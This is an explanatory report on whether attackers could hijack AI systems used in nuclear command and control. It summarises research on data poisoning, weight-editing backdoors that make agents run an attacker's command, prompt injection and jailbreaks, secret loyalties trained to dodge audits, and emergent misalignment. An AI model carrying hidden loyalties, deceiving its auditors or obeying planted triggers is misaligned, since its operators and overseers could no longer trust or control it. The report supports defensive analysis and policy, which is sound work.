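# Hijacked AI and nuclear weapons: can attackers change what an AI system does, and why this argues against giving it launch authority

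## What is a hijacked AI system, and what is nuclear command and control?

Hijacking an AI system means making it serve an attacker's ends instead of its owner's. Some hijacking techniques act on a system long before anyone uses it, and others act while it runs. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. The policy question is whether the possibility of hijacking is a good reason to keep AI out of launch decisions, and how strong a reason it is. The answer depends on where an AI system's behaviour comes from, because that is where attackers can change it, and on what the machines in a nuclear command system are required to do.

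### How a model gets its behaviour

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and people wrote most of it by hand. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) calls this "first wave" AI, in which human experts write if-then rules and a machine applies them. These systems do well in predictable settings and often badly in situations the experts didn't anticipate. But when one raises an alarm, an engineer can, at least in principle, find the rule that triggered it.

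Current AI systems are instead built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how training produces that behaviour. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights. During training, whenever the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model does a little better. After enough repetitions, the early layers of an image model may respond to edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, without a programmer specifying any of these features.

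Developers do this in stages. They first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples and acquires a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model for a job by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Finally, they combine the model with other software, such as filters, search tools and links to other programs, to make a working AI system. From that point the weights normally stay fixed, and what the system does depends on the weights and whatever input reaches it, which might be a typed question, a web page or a satellite image.

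A trained model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights. No single number stands for "treat this radar track as hostile", and no line of text gives the conditions under which the model will do so. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that tools can flag an unauthorised change to program code, but a malicious training example becomes part of the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace. Researchers can analyse the weights, but their methods don't produce anything like a readable listing. People mostly find out what a model does by running it and watching, which covers only the inputs they thought to try.

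### Integrity, and where an attacker can reach in

Security engineers commonly divide their work into three aims: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to data and systems), and availability (keeping data and systems working when someone needs them). Banerjee and Aarne give an AI example of a threat to each: stealing a model's weights, planting hidden behaviour in a model, and flooding a data centre with traffic to knock it out. Hijacking is an attack on integrity, which they argue gets the least attention of the three, partly because an outage costs a company money immediately.

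In the narrow sense, data has *integrity* if nobody has altered it without authorization since it was created, transmitted or stored. This is one definition in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also a NIST publication, uses the term more widely. It defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes an AI system fail at its intended purpose and produce outputs that suit the adversary.

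Standard checks can confirm that a model's file has not changed since the developer saved it. However, they will pass a model trained on malicious examples, because the damage was done before the file was saved. They will also pass an unaltered model that is following instructions hidden in an email.

An attacker can reach a model's behaviour through its training data, its weights or its inputs.

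Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may not need access to the developer's premises, since so much of the data comes from the open internet.

Anyone with enough access to the finished model, whether an employee, an intruder or a supplier, can alter its weights or replace them. Many organisations build on models that others have trained, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that this makes them more vulnerable.

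Attackers can change what a system does through its inputs, without altering its training data or weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite doctored images that caused vision systems to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them.

Some attacks, such as backdoors, combine these routes. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker usually has to plant the behaviour during training or in the weights, and later get the trigger into the input.

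Only some integrity attacks aim at control. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. Performance tests tend to reveal sabotage but may miss subversion. Subversion ranges from a crude political slant, through backdoors, to what they call secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to advance one person's or group's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

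### Two other ways an AI system can fail

AI systems can also go wrong with no attacker involved, and these cases are easily confused with hijacking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), sorts the routes to serious harm partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent. The paper's example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system acts against its developer's intentions without being told to, because training gave it aims or biases the developer did not want. In misuse, a user gives the system harmful instructions.

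Hijacking is closest to misuse, but a hijacker need not be a user. The legitimate operators may be giving proper instructions to a system that no longer follows them. From the outside, a hijacked model can look exactly like a misaligned one, but its unwanted aim was chosen by a person. Banerjee and Aarne's list of possible attackers includes states, terrorist groups, insiders with legitimate access, and even other AI systems that are themselves misaligned, which makes hijacking harder still to separate from misalignment.

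The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues argue that where there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically. Their remedies for mistakes also include not deploying AI where the stakes are extreme. Test error rates are a less reliable guide when there is an adversary. If a system errs once in ten thousand test cases, and service conditions resemble the tests, it will err at about that rate in service. But someone who has planted a fault can choose when it appears, including at a moment that no test resembled.

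### What nuclear command and control does

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines the US nuclear command and control system as the people, equipment and systems that let the President make informed, executable nuclear decisions under any circumstances. It counts over 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, phone lines and radio terminals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) gives a figure of more than 200. The system has grown piece by piece since the 1950s rather than being designed as a whole, and people who work on it often call it a patchwork.

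The US Department of Defense lists five functions of nuclear command and control: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (getting orders carried out and preventing unauthorised use) and force management (keeping the forces trained and ready). A single crisis is easier to follow as a sequence of steps. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the department's official handbook, supplies most of the detail.

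1. Warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile. Staff combine these data with intelligence.
2. Assessment. Officers confirm the readings by voice with the sensor sites, and a senior commander judges whether an attack is really in progress. The system looks for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that one kind of fault cannot produce both readings.
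3. Planning. Military staffs prepare targets and strike plans, largely in advance, and adjust them as forces and circumstances change.
4. Decision. The assessment reaches the President over an emergency conference, along with advice from the Secretary of Defense and military commanders. Only the President can authorise nuclear use.
5. Transmission. Command posts send the order to the forces as a coded message over land lines, satellites and relay aircraft.
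6. Execution. The crews of missiles, submarines and bombers carry it out. They need a code from outside to do so.

The time available for all this varies widely. A land-based missile can cross between continents in under thirty minutes. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders who mean to launch before incoming warheads land may have only minutes, while in other crises they could deliberate for days or weeks. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, also separates two terms that many writers merge: nuclear command and control (NC2), which is the exercise of authority over the weapons, and NC3, which is the means of exercising it. AI could become part of NC3 without anyone having decided to give it a share of the authority over the weapons.

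Most public information about nuclear command and control concerns the American system, and other states' systems differ. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* says that China is adding modern technology to a much simpler base than the ageing American one, and that North Korea's arrangements are hard to assess at all.

### The always/never requirement

Nuclear command and control must ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never detonate otherwise. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the handbook, insiders call this the "always/never rule".

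The United States sets numerical limits on the "never" side. Under normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. A person must enter the signal that conveys human intent, and designers may not store that signal inside the weapon. Whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two qualified people must be present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other.

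These figures cover accidents, where the dangers are lightning, heat and impact, which engineers can test against. The United States relies on codes, locks and procedures to prevent deliberate unauthorised use. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a machine-learning system under attack. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that cryptographers can give for some of their methods, so people trust a defence because it has worked so far.

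The two demands also conflict. Extra codes and checks make an unauthorised launch harder, but they slow an authorised one. A backup, such as the American aircraft that can launch land-based missiles if the ground control centres fail, makes retaliation more certain but adds another launch route to guard. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's judgement that meeting both demands in full is effectively impossible. In security terms, "always" depends mainly on availability and "never" on integrity, though false data could defeat either. A hijacked system might support a launch nobody should have ordered, or hide an attack that would have prompted retaliation.

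### What "giving AI control" could mean

AI can be involved in nuclear command and control in at least five ways, which differ in how much must still happen between the software's output and a launch. Public debate often treats AI control as a single thing that a state either allows or forbids.

| Level | What the AI does | What still stands before a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Background work | Helps with maintenance, weapon safety or scientific research | The entire command process |
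| 2. Adjacent systems | Processes intelligence, surveillance or conventional military data that also reach nuclear staffs | The entire command process, though its members may not know that AI shaped the data |
| 3. Warning analysis | Sorts sensor data and flags or dismisses possible attacks | Commanders' assessment, the leader's decision, the crews |
| 4. Recommended options | Drafts or ranks responses for the leader | The leader's decision, the crews |
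| 5. Launch authority | Orders or carries out the use of nuclear weapons | At most, crews acting on the order or a supervisor able to stop it |

Shanahan sees clear value and little risk in much of level 1. Although level 2 is some distance from the weapons, it worries him because an error or manipulation there can affect nuclear decisions without anyone noticing. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a US Navy officer's thesis, made an early proposal for level 3. It suggested using image-recognition models to identify false alarms in sensor data before they set off a crisis. Levels 3 and 4 are both decision support, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information for a human who decides. Their safety depends heavily on how that human treats the output, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's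 output without enough checking, makes them less safe.

Software that relays orders doesn't fit well into these levels. It makes no decisions, but crews act on what it delivers, so it requires nearly as much caution as level 5.

Levels 4 and 5 differ in what happens if people do nothing. With a human "in the loop", the system acts only after a person approves. With a human "on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A launch system with a human on the loop still belongs at level 5, because the launch goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing or responds a few minutes late.

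## Can attackers alter an AI model through its training data or its weights?

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in AI models by poisoning their training data and by editing their weights, and the altered models usually still passed ordinary tests. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers gave themselves the access an attacker would need, so it is good evidence of what an attacker could do with that access but much weaker evidence of how easily anyone could get it.

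### The first backdoors

In early work from 2017, researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. They doctored a small number of pictures to include a trigger, gave them false labels, and added them to the training data. The trained classifier handled ordinary pictures correctly but gave the researchers' chosen answer when a picture contained the trigger. Researchers who study language models still cite one of the 2017 papers, by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, when they define a backdoor attack.

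Language models seemed at first to be harder to poison, because developers train them on so much text. Researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of that text, and a 2024 experiment used 0.1%. A medium-sized model may train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 0.1%, an attacker would need to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each. On this assumption, poisoning would get harder as models and their data sets grew.

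### How many poisoned documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the assumption was wrong, at least for simple behaviours. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Bigger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The team also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

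The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The team ran 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or improbability, of the resulting text. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. The rise was over 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack didn't work with 100.

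The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens, and about 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on 260 billion. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could explain why the extra clean text doesn't dilute the poisoned text enough to stop the attack. Presumably it also helps the attacker that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, and so doesn't teach the model to respond to it differently.

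The team also found in other settings that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one, they taught a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In another, they poisoned the fine-tuning of two finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that the models would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, it still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

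These results have limits. Producing gibberish and switching languages are very simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones would need more poisoned documents. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. The team put the poisoned documents directly into the data set, so they did not test whether documents planted on the open web would end up there. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable product. In the German experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

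### Would planted text get in, and would its effect last?

Developers don't train on everything they download. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left by a stranger on a website would end up in a training set, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and simulated the comments to avoid posting on real sites.

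About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When software reduced those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments came through, and 5.5% of these survived developers' junk filters. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the final data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated posting. They also examined online advertising, which failed because the text of the adverts never reached the training data.

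This estimate should be combined cautiously with the figure of 250, because Souly and colleagues got that figure using documents that were partly gibberish. Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed that kind of poison, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survived in recognisable form. An attacker would probably need natural-looking text, and nobody has shown that 250 natural-looking documents are enough to produce a dangerous behaviour.

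*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether poisoned training data can give a model a dangerous behaviour. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, poisoned up to 0.1% of a set of 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on it. They put each model through the later training stages with clean data, which turned it into an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, in this case running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

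At the highest dose, the largest agent issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger. It almost never did so without the trigger, and it scored about as well as a clean model on ordinary tests. The trigger in this version would occur naturally in the target's normal work, so the attacker would never need access to the finished system.

Hu and colleagues' 92.7% counts a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure makes sense for an attacker who can wait for many chances, but the rate for a single attempt would be lower. The dose of poisoned data was also large, at a tenth of a percent of the data set, or about half a million documents. A different kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts at the same dose, and on 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 documents. The planted behaviour was again a fixed response, and it remains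 an open question whether poisoning can plant something more flexible, such as a command that adapts to the situation.

The two studies also found opposite effects of model size. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, success rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights to favour one company over its rival, and found that larger models kept less of the bias after clean fine-tuning. The smallest kept about 40% of the effect, and one about eleven times its size kept less than 15%. The behaviours were very different, which may explain the discrepancy. Extrapolating from models this small could overstate or understate how vulnerable the largest ones are.

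A military system's exposure to these attacks depends on where its model came from. If a developer trains a small model only on its own radar and satellite records, attackers can't corrupt the training data through the public web, but the people who handle those records could still tamper with them. If the developer instead adapts a general-purpose language model, the system inherits whatever that model learned from the web.

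### The DeepSeek R1 case

At least one claimed case of data poisoning involves a commercial model, R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A pseudonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator collects jailbreaks, which are inputs that make models ignore their safety rules, and publishes them in public code repositories. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a short request referring to this work made R1 drop its safeguards, even without an internet connection, and concludes that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the text in the repositories.

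Banerjee and Aarne treat the case as established, describing it as a successful backdoor and as proof that attacks on AI integrity are already happening outside the laboratory.

The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. The person who wrote the text in question co-wrote the account, which appeared on the site of 0DIN, a seller of AI security services. It includes none of R1's training data, no comparison with a similar model not trained on the repositories, and no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1's safeguards were also weak to begin with, so the fact that a request got past them is poor evidence of poisoning. *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes getting past the safeguards of DeepSeek's models with general techniques that needed little or no expertise.

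A similar episode involving Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows how easily people can confuse prompt injection with data poisoning. Some observers called it data poisoning, but Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched planted text from the web while the model was running. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at Cato Networks, classed it as prompt injection but added that it could become data poisoning if a model learned from the same repositories.

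R1 may well have learned from them, since developers collect public code in bulk. But that would show at most that a model picked up some jailbreak text from the web, which is far less than an attacker designing a hidden behaviour, getting it into a particular model and being able to rely on it later.

### Changing a finished model

An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't have to plant training data that web crawlers will collect and filters will miss. Experiments on this kind of attack mostly use open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify.

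In November 2026, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues described a method called Lazarus in *Lazare, veni foras*. They planted backdoors by changing the weights of fewer than ten neurons, the simple processing units that make up a model, without retraining the whole model or changing anything else in its file. When the trigger appeared, the model put out a short command from the attacker, which an agent built on that model would run with whatever permissions it had. A short command is enough to download a much longer program, so the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

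The team tried this on three open-weight models, with between 8 and 31 billion weights. In the smallest, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in a single layer. The altered model issued the command at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present, and never did so in the team's tests when it was absent. Results for the other two, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, varied more, from 51% to 99.5% depending on the set-up, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The altered Qwen model kept most of its abilities, and its score on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%.

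These percentages measure how often a model produced the command, not how often a whole attack would succeed. The researchers staged one complete demonstration in a test environment, where an altered agent repaired a server normally for a few steps and then downloaded and ran their script. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the method, which works only for someone who can already change the weights.

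Zeng and colleagues made a small change to a model's weights that left its performance largely intact. A developer who watches only for a sudden drop in quality could easily miss such a change. Lazarus therefore weakens Banerjee and Aarne's argument for ranking direct changes to weights as a lower priority than data poisoning. They argued that such changes leave clear traces, but they had in mind much larger, cruder changes, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, which make a model visibly worse.

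The attack may not require much expertise either. According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, came up with its central idea without help in February 2026. In November 2026, *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) showed that AI agents could plant backdoors in open-weight vision models by editing their weights directly, for less than $30 each. The attacks succeeded 93% to 100% of the time on models that screen images for harmful content, and 78% to 100% of the time on models that read text in images. None of these models does military work, but proposals to use AI for missile warning also rely on models that interpret images.

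An attacker can also poison the materials that other people use for fine-tuning. *Trained to betray*, by another Microsoft team (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), examines this route for coding agents, which write and run software. It describes how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, can lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. An honest and careful developer may still introduce the problem by using a data set or starting model from someone else.

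Malware scanners can find malicious code hidden in a model's file, but they are not much help against behaviour the model has learned, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats as a separate and subtler problem.

### Who could get access

An attacker without special access can poison only public data. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", since the attacker can't control whether the poisoned text gets past the filters, whether a developer selects it, or what the model learns from it. They expect terrorist groups to be limited mostly to crude attempts like this. Systems that keep learning from their users are a partial exception, because anyone with an account can supply some of the data.

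Suppliers are in a much better position to alter a model. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whose staff an attacker might infiltrate. According to Zeng and colleagues, people also often run copies of open-weight models that someone has compressed, trained further or merged with another model and then put on a public site. As *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out, the high cost of training encourages such sharing, and an attacker who compromises one popular model may reach many of its users. A defence ministry that buys an AI system from a contractor may therefore get a model that has been changed by people it doesn't know about.

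Insiders can do even more. Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so poisoning it usually takes someone within the company. That person can study the filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check this private data less strictly than they check text from the web. They worry particularly about senior executives and the engineers who train models. Executives can override security controls and more easily explain unusual access. The engineers handle the data and weights directly, often with little oversight. An outsider who steals an employee's account, or takes control of the systems that assemble and store a model, can do much of what an insider can.

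States can combine all of these approaches by publishing text at scale, breaking into networks, interfering with suppliers, and recruiting or placing employees. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, restrained mainly by the diplomatic consequences of being caught. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, with terrorists less likely to succeed, and largely dismiss ordinary criminals, who can make money more easily with ransomware. This ranking is a judgement based on motives and resources, since there are hardly any confirmed incidents to count. It is still a concern for nuclear command because the attackers with the most skill and patience are governments, and some of them have an obvious interest in how a rival's warning or planning software behaves.

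Any of these attackers who got in might still be unable to plant the behavior they wanted. The experiments above planted fixed responses to a trigger, and planting a secret loyalty would be considerably more ambitious.

### What a signature on a model file proves

One standard defence against tampering is a cryptographic signature. The developer runs the finished model file through a function that produces a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. The developer then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and use the matching public key to check it against the signature.

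If the check succeeds, the file is the same one that the holder of the secret key signed. The check therefore detects some of the attacks above. If someone alters a signed model on a download site, or swaps it for a different one on its way to the customer, the check will fail, however small the change.

A signature can reveal changes made to a model after it was signed, but it doesn't show that the model was clean when the developer signed it. If an engineer tampers with the weights before signing, the signature will still be valid. Anyone who steals the secret key can also produce valid signatures. And when a contractor fine-tunes or compresses a signed model, the result is a new file that needs a new signature, from someone who may know very little about how the original was made.

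Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend signing the checkpoints that developers save during training and verifying where each one came from at every stage. This leaves an attacker fewer places to swap in a different model unnoticed.

A detector that Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build, which had no access to the original weights, caught 91.4% of the models altered by Lazarus and raised a false alarm on 9.7% of clean ones. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He argued that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original, unmodified weights. That comparison would expose an edit made after the original was saved, but if the original was trained on poisoned data, the two files would match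 and both would contain the backdoor.

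## Can tampering change an AI system's goals?

Researchers have trained small models to favour one person's interests under narrow conditions. People who worry about an attacker changing an AI system's goals usually have in mind a model that plans on behalf of a hidden beneficiary in any situation, and nobody has publicly shown such a model.

### What a goal is in a trained model

A model's goals are not written explicitly anywhere in its weights, so people have to infer them from what the model does. A workable definition is that a model has a goal if it steers towards the same outcome in varied situations, including unfamiliar ones, and changes its actions when the old ones would no longer produce that outcome. This definition leaves open whether the model wants anything the way a person does.

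Suppose someone tampers with an AI office assistant to benefit a particular supplier. If the assistant recommends the supplier whenever a code word appears, even where the recommendation is absurd, it has a planted response. But if it drafts tender criteria that suit the supplier and leaves late deliveries out of a summary of the supplier's record, it has a goal in the behavioural sense, because its varied actions all serve the same outcome.

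*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes much the same distinction. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the model's response in advance, while one who plants a general loyalty chooses only the aim. The model must then represent who the beneficiary is and what they want, recognise an opportunity, weigh the risk of exposure and pick a suitable action, none of which a backdoor requires.

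*A research agenda for secret loyalties* counts a loyalty as secret only if someone caused it intentionally and nobody has disclosed it to the people who run, check or use the model. It classifies loyalties by the range of situations that activates them and by how freely the model chooses its actions.

| Type | When the model acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | When a fixed trigger appears | Gives a fixed response |
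| Narrow secret loyalty | In one particular kind of situation | Gives varied responses of one kind, all favouring the beneficiary |
| General secret loyalty | Whenever it finds an opportunity | Takes whatever action best serves the beneficiary |

Tampering has to be intentional, so some cases that look similar do not count. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from information the model had about who made it. If so, the model favoured Musk's opinions without anyone having tampered with it.

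All three types in the table are what Banerjee and Aarne call subversion, which, unlike sabotage, gives a model a new aim. They consider a general political slant the mildest kind because evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions.

Banerjee and Aarne argue that whether an attack produces a backdoor or a general loyalty may depend more on the model's abilities than on the method of attack. Poisoned data that gives a weak model a crude bias might give a stronger one an aim it can pursue intelligently. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but might gain them soon. If they are right about the role of ability, failing to produce a general loyalty in a small model would be weak evidence that it can't be done in the largest ones.

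### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, ran the most detailed public test so far. They fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion-weight versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They wanted each model to encourage harmful acts that favoured a particular politician when a conversation met a certain condition, and to behave like an ordinary assistant otherwise.

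The training and test conversations came from different AI models, so the tampered models could not rely on familiar phrasing. In 200 conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared 70.0% of the time in the smallest and largest models and 69.5% in the middle one. In another 200 that involved the right politician but did not meet the condition, the models behaved normally 97.5% to 98.5% of the time. When the condition was met for a different politician, they behaved normally in at least 99 of 100 conversations.

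An AI judge scored these conversations. Its scores matched the researchers' own labels on 45 of 50, and all five errors marked loyalty where there was none, so the true activation rate is probably a little below 70%. The conversations that should not have activated the loyalty were designed to resemble those that should, so the models would presumably misfire less often in everyday use.

These models recognised the right kind of situation in new wording and told one politician from another, so they were doing more than matching a phrase. But all they did was encourage a user in conversation. The experiment gave them no other way to help the politician, so it could not show whether they would have used one. They had a conditional tendency, which falls well short of a goal in the behavioural sense.

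The loyalty was also much harder to plant than a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger gave the 7-billion-weight model a backdoor with a fixed trigger and response, and it worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations and still activated only about 70% of the time. The two data sets were built differently, so their sizes are only roughly comparable, but the gap supports the argument in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a loyalty needs far more poisoned data than the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor.

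Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. They used five fixed techniques, including asking direct questions and making the model continue an answer the auditor had started, and ran each one 30 times per model at each level of auditor knowledge. The detection rate was 0% when the auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, when they knew to look for a secret loyalty, and even when they knew what activated it. Once they knew which politician it favoured, direct questions revealed the loyalty 10% to 17% of the time, while some other techniques still found nothing.

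An automated auditing agent, Petri, did little better. Its scores hardly distinguished the tampered models from untouched ones until it had both the politician's name and the activating condition. When Petri had both, researchers who read the transcripts saw the loyalty in 40% to 50% of audits. However, they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits of the untampered version of the smallest model.

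The audits failed partly because the loyalty seldom appeared in them. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that it activated less reliably outside their main test. They also trained three models on data containing between about 3% and 12.5% poisoned conversations. These models showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the main test conversations but in only three of 300 Petri audits. The audits therefore show that a check can miss a rare behaviour, but they provide much less evidence about whether a model can actively deceive its auditors. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that examine a model's internal workings.

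Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from each data set and rated how worrying each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding a single poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

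Those numbers are very small, and the poisoned conversations contained openly harmful encouragement, which is fairly easy to spot. An attacker who wanted a model to slant its summaries or omit inconvenient facts could use much blander examples. The check also requires the training data, which a defence ministry buying a finished model may never receive.

### Attempts at broader loyalties

Lamerton and Roger describe their models as the first with narrow secret loyalties, but a milder example appeared a few months earlier. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours to test auditing tools. One of the 14 behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy. They planted it in a version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, more than twice the size of Lamerton and Roger's largest model, and trained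 the model not to admit to it. This loyalty was broader in that it covered a whole subject area, but it changed only the slant of the model's answers.

In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, ShayanShamsi describes small models that need no trigger and adapt their wording to the conversation. They are loyal to a brand or, in one case, to the film *Shrek*. That model promotes *Shrek* when asked about films and behaves normally on other topics.

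None of these experiments shows a model that plans for its beneficiary, waits for a good moment and adapts when circumstances change. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce one. The project description *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, from the research training programme MATS, also raises the question of how broad a planted loyalty can be.

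*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is less cautious. It lists three conditions for a secret loyalty to be catastrophic: the attacker can train the intended aim into the model, the model can conceal it, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to act on it. The essay says the first condition is already met, or nearly so. The published experiments support that for narrow tendencies and slanted opinions, but the essay is mainly about much broader loyalties, for which the claim is a forecast.

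### When narrow training has broad effects

Training can change a model's behavior far beyond what the training examples cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

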